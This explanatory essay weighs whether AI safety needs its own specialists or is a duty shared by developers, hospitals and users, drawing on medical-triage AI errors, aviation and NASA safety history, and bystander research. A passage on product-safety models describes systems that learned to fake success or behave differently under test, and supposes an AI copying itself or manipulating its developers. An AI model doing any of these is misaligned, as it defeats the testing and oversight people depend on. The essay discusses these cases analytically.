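# Whether AI safety is a distinct discipline or a responsibility shared by everyone who builds or uses AI

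## What it means to call AI safety a discipline or a shared duty

AI safety is work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a similar definition and show that many researchers would accept it if asked, though those researchers often work with a narrower one. People who agree on the definition can still disagree about who should do the work. On the specialist view, AI safety needs its own experts, research and institutions. On the shared-duty view, it is a normal obligation of everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI. The choice between these views affects who has to act before something goes wrong and who is accountable afterwards.

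### A hospital and its triage assistant

Suppose a hospital adds an AI assistant to its phone app. Patients describe their symptoms and the assistant tells them how urgently they need care, a task known as triage. The hospital pays another company for access to the underlying language model. A 36-year-old man with asthma writes that he is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The assistant tells him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but he should go to an emergency department immediately.

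The hospital is imaginary, but the advice came from a real product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short patient descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance, and compared 960 responses with the urgency levels that three physicians had assigned. In 28 of 32 responses, the tool recommended that the asthma patient get care within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations described his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

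In the study's main result, the tool underrated 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). Those responses covered only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the tool had to pick one of four urgency levels. It made no such error in 128 responses on textbook emergencies such as stroke. Newer models still sometimes underrate urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The two studies used different cases, so comparing their figures does not measure progress.

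Real hospitals are close to the imaginary one. Duke Cancer Institute is putting an AI voice agent on the nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In the pilot, the share of calls going straight to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds.

Three parties are involved in the asthma answer. The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and releases it. (The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" for the party that puts a system on the market.) The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, here the hospital. The user is the individual who operates the system or takes its advice. Here that is the patient, but with other tools it would be a nurse or a clerk. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Anthropic is targeting health systems with Claude* describes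 a real example in which Anthropic develops the model, the Arizona-based hospital group Banner Health deploys it as a private staff chatbot, and more than 55,000 employees are the potential users. Often another company turns a developer's model into a medical product, which makes it partly a developer and partly a deployer.

So who should have prevented the answer?

The developer is an obvious candidate for responsibility, because the error arose in the model and a test with a few dozen patient descriptions was enough to expose it. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a particular hospital is using it with patients who cannot breathe.

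The hospital does know that. It chose to put the assistant where a nurse might have been, and it could have required that a person handle anyone short of breath. Some hospitals claim this role. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut offers patients a chatbot called PatientGPT, made with the clinical AI company K Health. In the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), its chief executive says that keeping the tool inside the hospital's own system lets staff oversee its quality, and that the tool can triage. Yet the hospital group told Fierce Healthcare, in *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*, that the tool does not diagnose, prescribe or operate autonomously. Those two statements depend on a distinction between triage and diagnosis, but telling someone that he can wait two days is already a judgement about how ill he is.

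That leaves the user. The patient could have ignored the advice, but he asked because he did not know. People expect more of a user who is a member of staff, but a British case from 2025 illustrates how that expectation can fail. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* reports that a healthy man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening after Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable heart disease and added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. A clerk at the GP practice had spotted problems in the draft, but got distracted and saved the wrong version. A National Health Service representative called the episode a one-off human error. That describes the clerk's mistake accurately, but leaves out the company whose tool invented the diagnoses and the practice that relied on one person to catch errors before they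 entered the record. A second user, a nurse, caught and corrected the mistake the next day.

In most US states, the care provider is currently liable when clinical AI harms a patient, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, argues that physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI each bear distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its proposal also challenges indemnification clauses, the contract terms under which one side agrees to cover the other's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who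 should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA's non-binding framework of October 2026 says accountability should follow each party's authority, its control, its knowledge of the risks and its ability to prevent or limit harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Physicians stand to gain if liability moves to others, but the principle still deserves to be considered on its merits.

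### Knowledge and duty

Asking who should have prevented an AI failure combines two separate questions. The first, about knowledge, is whether AI safety has methods and findings that need specialists. The second, about duty, is who must act and who is accountable for failure.

Knowledge from outside AI can be enough to recognize an unsafe answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues work mainly in hospital and medical-school departments, and they needed only ordinary emergency medicine to see that the asthma answer was wrong. They write that no experienced clinician would have delayed care in such a case. It is less clear whether ordinary medicine could explain why the model identified the warning sign and then dismissed it, or establish whether a fix for asthma would work for other illnesses. Those seem more like problems for people who study models.

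Neither finding would settle who is responsible. The hospital might still owe its patients a nurse on the line even if only a dozen people in the world could explain the failure. If any competent doctor could explain it, there might still be good reason to hold the developer responsible, since the developer can fix the model once for every hospital that uses it.

All four combinations of answers are coherent, and everyday life has examples of each.

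| | A few parties owe the duty | Everyone involved owes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety needs specialist knowledge** | Lifts: trained engineers inspect them and passengers simply ride. *For AI:* expert bodies test models, and hospitals may rely on the results. | Infection control: hospitals employ specialists, and every nurse must also wash their hands. *For AI:* specialists devise the tests and safeguards, and developers, hospitals and staff must all apply them. |
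| **Ordinary competence is enough** | An icy shop doorstep: anyone could clear it, but the job is the shopkeeper's. *For AI:* good general engineering suffices, and the law holds the developer alone to it. | Fire doors: anyone can see that a door is blocked, and everyone in the building must keep it clear. *For AI:* sound engineering and sound clinical practice suffice, and each party owes its part. |

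Infection control involves both specialist knowledge and a shared duty. Nurses must wash their hands even though there are infection-control specialists, and that duty doesn't imply that the specialists lack expertise of their own. This combination matters most for the argument over AI because people often talk as though no field had both. The specialist view is mostly about whether safety requires its own body of knowledge, while the shared-duty view is mostly about who is responsible for it, so one person can consistently hold both.

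Nerlich's (2024) comparison in *AI safety* helps show why the columns of the table do not follow from the rows. A parachute has a single use, so its maker can make it safe by building it properly, and the duty can rest largely with the maker. Guns and language models have many uses, and their makers have a much harder time ruling out the bad ones. A language model, for example, can write a kind letter or a blackmail note. Making parachutes and making guns both take expertise, but in Nerlich's comparison, where the duty falls depends on how much the maker can control.

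The two questions are related because knowledge of the risks is one of the AMA's four grounds for accountability, so a party that knows more may be more accountable. But it is only one of the four, and that knowledge can be quite modest. A hospital manager can read a study like Ramaswamy's and send the wheezing patients to a nurse without being able to run such a study.

### What makes a field a discipline

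A body of knowledge becomes a discipline only when people organise around it. They agree on problems and methods, train newcomers, run journals and conferences, and create full-time posts. Eventually they gain the power to decide who counts as an expert.

Some of the disagreement over whether AI safety is a discipline is about how many of these marks a field must have, which is partly a matter of taste. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "discipline" and "field" interchangeably for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into a subject, and they think AI safety clearly qualifies. They also note that some readers will want to reserve "discipline" for communities with more institutional recognition, such as their own university departments.

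AI safety has a fair number of its own problems and methods. Its researchers practise red-teaming, in which testers play the part of ill-intentioned users, and interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations to explain its outputs. Its institutions developed more slowly. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a "nascent" community that had no independent conference and met in workshops at the large AI conferences. Five years later, the field was debating rules for its own conduct. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to share their research materials publicly, so that outsiders can check and challenge the claims of a close-knit group. The code is only a proposal, and it responds to the worry that the community has relied too much on trust and reputation.

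The most contested mark of a discipline is the power to decide who counts as an expert. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses the label "wrong experts" for accomplished AI researchers who dismiss the risks without having studied AI safety, and compares them to a cement specialist who offers opinions on where to put the emergency exits. Nerlich, who views this power from outside the field, writes that AI safety work goes on in transport, medicine, finance and social care, but that the experts who get public attention are the ones who talk about threats to human existence.

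The field's boundaries matter because they influence which projects funders support, whom researchers work with and which results researchers take seriously. They also influence who advises governments on AI safety, because governments invite the people the field recognises as its experts.

### The two views at their strongest

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction.

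The specialist view starts from how AI models are made. A model's behaviour emerges from training, so the people who built it cannot reliably predict what it will do in a new situation. As models become more capable, people also lose the ability to check the models' work directly, and a model that behaves well under test might behave differently elsewhere. These problems have their own literature, which people who build AI may not know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 63% of the AI experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. It also found that 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. If the worst failures could be catastrophic,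 nobody can count on learning from them afterwards, so some people have to work on these problems in advance and full time, in institutions that can say no to the people selling the product.

The shared-duty view starts from where harm happens. An AI assistant can harm a patient by telling someone with a failing airway to stay at home, but only after a hospital has put it into use and decided what it may say without a nurse. Research institutes take no part in that decision. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* argues that AI has so many applications that it is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that whether it does harm depends on how people choose to apply it. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* applies the view to staffing. Its author, who has 15 years of experience in cybersecurity, says that people in that profession work throughout the economy, not mainly at the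 firms that make the underlying tools, and uses the name "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety is finished where the product is made. Supporters of the view often cite aviation, where pilots and mechanics share safety duties with the manufacturer. They also fear that a separate safety profession would lead engineers and hospital managers to treat safety as another department's job, giving them a reason not to ask what the assistant tells patients.

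## How aviation and spaceflight divided safety work, 1912 to today

The comparison with aviation partly supports the shared-duty view. Airlines and manufacturers expect pilots, mechanics and cabin crew to report hazards, but they also depend on full-time crash investigators, hazard analysts and government inspectors. After NASA lost space shuttles in 1986 and 2003, investigators found both times that its safety specialists had depended on the managers whose decisions they were supposed to check.

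### From crash investigation to confidential reporting

Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, dates the first independent investigation of an air crash to 1912 and the creation of Britain's investigation body to 1915. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, gives an example of how the industry learned from crashes. Early pilots forgot to lower the landing gear, and manufacturers added warning systems only after accidents showed they were needed.

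Engineers on US ballistic missile programmes in the 1950s and 1960s had to find hazards before accidents happened, because a single mistake with a fuelled missile could destroy the silo and everyone in it. They developed system safety, the engineering discipline that looks for hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisations. An analyst lists the ways the system could cause harm and rates each by likelihood and severity. Designers then remove the worst hazards or add protection against them, and someone with authority formally accepts the remaining risk. The US Department of Defense wrote this method into a standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. Much of the work needs specialists, because parts that each work correctly can still cause an accident in combination, and a mechanic who fits one valve properly does not see how all the parts interact.

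In the United States, crash investigation also had to become independent of the regulator. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and placed it in the Department of Transportation, alongside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Investigators sometimes need to criticise the FAA, so in 1974 Congress passed a law making the board a separate agency. The NTSB works out the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. By law, its reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages.

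Ordinary staff gained a formal role in safety work soon afterwards. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Some weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the FAA and NASA opened a confidential system for anyone in aviation to report near misses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names. The FAA can penalize pilots but generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

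### How a safety management system works

Airlines now combine reporting, investigation and hazard analysis in a safety management system, a routine for finding and controlling risks before they cause accidents. One sign of such a risk would be several pilots at one airline approaching the same runway too fast and badly lined up.

1. The pilots report it. Mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can file reports too, and the airline promises not to punish honest mistakes, since people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet.
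2. Safety analysts assess the risk. They compare the reports with data from flight recorders, estimate how likely an aircraft is to run off the runway and how bad that would be, and look for a cause. Perhaps air traffic controllers are keeping aircraft too high for too long.
3. Managers choose controls. They might ask the controllers to change the procedure, or require pilots to abandon any approach that is still too fast at a set height. Every pilot then has to follow the new rule.
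4. Analysts monitor the results. If the fast approaches continue, the control has failed and the assessment starts again.
5. One named person, the accountable executive, answers for the whole system. FAA rules give this role to someone who controls the company's money and staff, and who remains responsible for safety after delegating the work.

Everyone reports hazards and follows the controls. Assessment and monitoring require people who can analyse flight data and know how accidents develop. One executive is responsible for the whole system, so if a hundred pilots report the same runway and nothing happens, that executive has clearly failed. The FAA adopted these requirements for airlines in 2015 and for aircraft manufacturers in 2024.

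### Challenger and the safety staff nobody called

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

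NASA had a safety organisation whose job was to catch such problems. In a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted with surprise that witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning the safety staff. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the evening before the launch, when NASA and Thiokol staff discussed whether to go ahead. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

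NASA's records showed that O-ring trouble was becoming more common before the Challenger accident, but nobody analysed the trend. On the shuttle's first nine flights, engineers found one case in joints of the type that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had at least one. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at NASA's Marshall centre, told the commission that "the data just jumps off the page at you" once someone assembled the figures properly.

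The commission gave two main reasons for the silence. The first was that NASA had cut its safety staff while increasing the number of flights, apparently because managers thought a shuttle in routine operation needed less checking. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The second reason was that safety offices at the Kennedy and Marshall centres reported to the managers whose work they checked.

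The commission therefore recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, with authority across the agency and no ties to the programmes it oversaw. NASA created an office that July. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, who were still funded by other programmes. Congress's auditors criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA left it in place.

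### Columbia and the right to stop a launch

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, a clear statement of the shared-duty view. The board concluded that this did not match reality. Engineers who suspected damage asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. Others described their worries in emails that never reached the mission's management team. Some engineers worked after hours to simulate a landing with burst tyres, which the board took as a sign that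 they were reluctant to raise the matter officially. The safety staff who attended the relevant meetings were largely silent.

The board traced much of this to money and authority. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so those offices relied on the programme they oversaw for their income. One safety official at the Johnson centre held four roles at once across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own work.

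The board's main recommendation on independence was a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide alone whether to waive them, and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the programme's safety staff, with a budget of its own. Warwick, in FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte on the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

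The board complained that NASA's system safety engineers already worked too far from mainstream engineering to influence designs, so it was not recommending that they move further away. It preferred the approach of the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In that programme, the engineers in charge of technical requirements are also responsible for safety, and they do not answer to the managers who control cost and schedule. The Navy also holds every individual responsible and asks for minority opinions. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whom a safety team reports to.

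The board supported independent checks with one statistical comparison. The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that verifies rockets for the US Air Force, takes no part in decisions about schedule or cost. Of the launches it verified, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their rockets and budgets, so independent verification might explain only part of the gap.

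### Boeing and the inspectors on its payroll

The FAA lets manufacturers do some of its certification work. Boeing's ordinary engineers design a part and show that it meets the rules. A designated unit of more than 1,000 people within Boeing can then approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft under FAA supervision. Its members legally represent the FAA in this work and must act independently of Boeing, although Boeing pays them. The main argument for the arrangement is that manufacturers have the expertise. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

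The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people, according to Fox Business' *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds*. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Congress responded with a law that required a panel of experts to examine how Boeing managed safety and delegated work.

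The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews for its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. In 2009, Boeing had told the FAA that it expected a formal safety management system to bring only small benefits. By 2024 it had a system whose documents followed the international framework, but many employees could not explain the system's purpose or their own part in it. The documents were complex and kept changing, and the only explanation in the note for one revision of the main manual was "Major Rewrite".

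Everyone at Boeing had a duty to raise concerns, and the company had also given staff an online portal for reporting them. Many distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, but those conversations did not consistently enter the safety management system. Managers who set pay and handled discipline might also have to investigate reports from their own part of the company, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation.

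The panel found a similar problem among the staff who acted for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect them, which helped, but their managers could still influence their salaries and furlough ranking. The FAA's own independence had weaknesses too. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's designated staff, without consulting either. The findings show that a company can write all the procedures for a safety management system and still be far from having one that works. They do not establish why the two aircraft crashed, because the panel did not investigate particular accidents. In its response to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

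A few weeks before the panel reported, the cover over an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Walsh notes in *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* (2025) that four critical bolts were missing. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and, after extensive inspections, raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

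The FAA has since returned some of the delegated work to Boeing. It had stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificate that each new aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, both found comparable production quality, so the FAA let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026 (FAA announcement, 2026). That is much better evidence than the three inspections the FAA relied on in 2023 when it tried to restore Boeing's authority over the 787, a decision that a government inspector general criticised, according to View from the Wing.

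Still, the comparison covered only the last check on aircraft whose design the FAA had already approved, while Boeing knew the FAA was watching closely. It can't show whether Boeing's designated staff would challenge their employer over a flaw in a new design. The FAA has kept more of the work of reviewing new designs for itself. Before it certified the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other novel or safety-critical features, according to an FAA statement (2026). OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October.

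### What AI could copy

The best argument for copying aviation is its safety record. Higgins puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an essay on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an average of about one fatal US accident a year over two decades, or one per 20 million flight hours. Some of this safety comes from better engines and navigation, so these figures don't measure the effect of aviation's safety institutions alone.

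The record has exceptions. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. NTSB investigators found that government data already recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners there. Collecting the reports did not prevent the collision because nobody acted on the pattern in time.

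Macrae recommends copying air-crash investigators, whom the industry calls "tin kickers" because they pick through wreckage. They examine the whole system, from the technology to the regulator, and leave blame to others. He argues that people often respond to AI failures by finding a single culprit, frequently the human operator, and he compares this to the blade runners of science fiction, who hunt down and destroy rogue machines. In the British case of the false diabetes diagnosis, air-crash investigators would treat "one-off human error" as the start of their inquiry.

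Macrae also reports how companies responded when the NTSB investigated crashes of partly automated cars. Tesla did not acknowledge the NTSB's recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, promised a safety management system within five years. The NTSB cannot give orders, so it needs another body to enforce its recommendations. In aviation, the FAA can turn them into binding rules.

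In 1997, US airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data, so that analysts could find dangerous trends before they led to accidents. Higgins suggests an equivalent for AI, with companies, regulators and academics as members. Every AI product would have a button for reporting unsafe answers to both the company and the joint body.

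The button would probably catch many errors, but only those that users recognise. A patient like the man with asthma may not know that the advice he got is dangerous, whereas a pilot knows when an approach is too fast. Nurses and doctors who see the patient later would be better placed to report the advice. The joint body would also need clinicians to judge the reports and people who understand the model to look for patterns, much as aviation's reporting system needs analysts.

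The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) puts more weight on training and culture. Its main example is a 1978 flight whose crew failed to make the captain understand that fuel was running low. The aircraft ran out and crashed in a suburb of Portland, Oregon, killing 10 people. Airlines then began training crews to speak up and captains to listen. The article refers to a "shared responsibility" for protecting users, but it also proposes separate licences for people who build AI and people who operate it, so the shared duty would still involve formally qualified specialists.

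### Where the comparison breaks down

One objection is that AI changes too quickly for aviation-style review. The FAA took almost a decade to review the MAX 7, a variant of an aircraft already in service. AI developers release new models so often that a review of that length would outlast the product.

How quickly a technology is replaced also affects how much people can learn from its failures. The essay on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website quotes from the NTSB's report on a 2018 engine failure. Investigators found that a fan blade had broken from metal fatigue after 32,636 flight cycles, each roughly one take-off and landing. A blade that failed in 2016 had lasted 38,152 cycles, and inspections had found cracks in 15 others at an average of about 33,000 cycles. Airlines can use these figures to work out when to inspect their own blades, but the figures exist only because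 many nearly identical blades had been in service for years. A developer may replace a language model before its users have built up a comparable record, and lessons from the old model may not apply to the new one.

The same example illustrates a second objection, that people understand aircraft far better than they understand AI models. Metallurgists could say where and why the crack began. Ramaswamy and colleagues could show that ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma emergency, but nobody could identify the fault inside the model that caused the error. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies essay argues that serious safety engineering requires this kind of knowledge and a habit of treating every oddity as a possible sign of disaster, and that AI companies have neither. The essay is polemical, and its claim that no AI developer is even mildly cautious goes further than its evidence, but its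 point about knowledge doesn't depend on that claim.

Poor understanding of a technology is less of an obstacle to investigating the organizations involved. The most useful findings about Columbia concerned budgets, reporting lines and a refused request for photographs. Similarly, an investigator who couldn't explain an AI model's internal workings could still ask a hospital and its AI supplier who approved the assistant for patients with breathing problems and whether a nurse had objected.

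Catastrophic AI risk is harder to fit into the comparison, because aviation learned from more than 89,000 accidents worldwide, by Higgins's count. Missile engineers also could not accept learning through accidents, so they relied on system safety, whose practitioners now criticise the AI safety field for neglecting their methods. But those methods require an analyst to foresee how a system might fail, which is difficult when its behaviour emerges from training.

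In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) raises a different objection, about when the checks take place. Under what he calls the product safety model, a company builds a system, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. He argues that this model fails for advanced AI.

Aircraft certification relies on the assumption that a wing behaves the same way in service as it does under test. AI may not behave the same way in use as in testing, and the difference might appear in exactly the cases that matter. Researchers once trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts, and it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. In another experiment, a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant in isolation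 and deleting the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test conditions and stop reproducing there, while carrying on as before outside the test. These systems were simple and had no intention to deceive, which makes the examples more worrying as evidence about testing, though they are little evidence of what advanced AI would want.

Korzekwa's second reason is that AI could do harm before anyone certifies or sells it. A faulty car endangers the public once it is on the road, but a sufficiently capable AI system might copy itself to other computers or manipulate its developers during training, so a check at the point of sale would come too late. In 2023 this was mostly an argument about future systems, though Korzekwa notes that some of the necessary steps require little intelligence. In 1988 a simple self-copying program, the Morris worm, reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly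 60,000 computers on the internet within a day.

He thinks product safety rules could form part of a wider approach, especially early on. His objection applies more to the final certificate than to aviation as a whole. The FAA reviews designs and inspects factories long before an aircraft carries passengers, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted its technical authority to control hazards throughout the shuttle's life. An AI developer could do something similar during training. Staff would report strange behaviour, analysts would assess it, and someone with no stake in the release date could order a halt.

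That person would need evidence to act on, and Korzekwa's first reason still applies here. NASA's engineers knew which part of Columbia they needed to see, and pictures of the wing might have settled the question. Nobody yet knows what evidence would do the same for a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

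## What research says about duties held by many people, 1968 to today

Some engineers who worried about the space shuttle Columbia never told the mission's managers. Psychologists have studied this kind of inaction since the 1960s, and economists have modelled it since the 1980s. Much of their work concerns diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. Shared duties can still get done, because a larger group contains more people who might act, and this can outweigh each person being less willing to.

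### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the press reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story led the psychologists Darley and Latané to stage an emergency for *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom with what seemed to be other students, whose voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. One voice mentioned a tendency to have seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The student could go and tell an assistant down the corridor, but could not know whether anyone else had done so.

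Of the 13 students who thought they alone could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. So did 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. Given more time, everyone in the first group reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the last group did.

The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students also said that the presence of others had not affected them, but the results contradict this. A manager who asks staff whether they are leaving safety to one another should probably not rely much on the answer.

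If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the rest, the victim's chance of getting help from at least one is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Applying this formula to the percentages above gives 85% with one listener, about 86% with two and about 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each one's reluctance, but the victim would have waited longer. Darley and Latané calculated that a lone listener would have helped within 45 seconds about half the time, and that no one in a group of five would have helped that quickly. These are rough estimates because the numbers of students were small.

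### Street conflicts on camera

Having more bystanders can make help more likely in a real emergency. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim, for example by pulling an aggressor away. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10%.

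Even so, on average, fewer than four of the 16 bystanders present intervened. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two people in the original dispute as a bystander, so some of the helpers were probably friends with their own reasons to get involved. Earlier estimates, based on police files and observers in bars, were that bystanders intervened in between 11% and 74% of incidents. Cameras probably catch small gestures that those methods miss.

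Unlike the students on the intercom, people in the street could see whether anyone had stepped in. That may explain part of the difference, although fights and seizures differ in other ways too. Like the students, a patient, clerk or other user who notices a bad answer from an AI system usually can't tell whether anyone else has already reported it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled diffusion of responsibility as a mathematical game. Suppose N hospitals use the same triage model and all notice that it underrates asthma. One good report would be enough to get the developer to fix it. Preparing the report costs a hospital £1,000 in staff time (c), but if nobody reports the fault, every hospital loses £10,000 (b). Each hospital wants the fault fixed but would prefer another hospital to report it.

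Let q be the probability that any one hospital stays silent. A hospital that reports loses c for certain. A silent hospital loses b only if all N − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N − 1). If reporting were the cheaper choice, every hospital would report, and then silence would become cheaper. If silence were cheaper, nobody would report, and then reporting would be worth it. The balance point is where both choices cost the same:

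c = b × q^(N − 1), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1))

The chance that all N hospitals stay silent is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). Here c/b is 0.1.

| Number of hospitals | Chance that a given hospital reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

A single hospital, which the formula does not cover, compares £1,000 with £10,000 and reports the fault. As the group grows, the chance that no hospital reports rises towards 10%. A hundred hospitals send 2.3 reports on average, which is more than enough, but because they cannot coordinate, they sometimes send five and sometimes none. Sharing the duty does not save them money either, because each hospital expects to lose £1,000 whether it reports or stays silent, the same amount it would lose by always reporting.

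These figures assume that the hospitals all face the same costs and losses and know what they are. They also assume that the hospitals decide at the same moment without talking to one another, care only about their own losses, and all report with the same probability. Without the last assumption, there are other stable outcomes in which one particular hospital always reports and the rest, knowing this, do not, so the fault is always reported. The hospitals' difficulty is agreeing on which one reports, and naming an owner solves that without changing anyone's costs.

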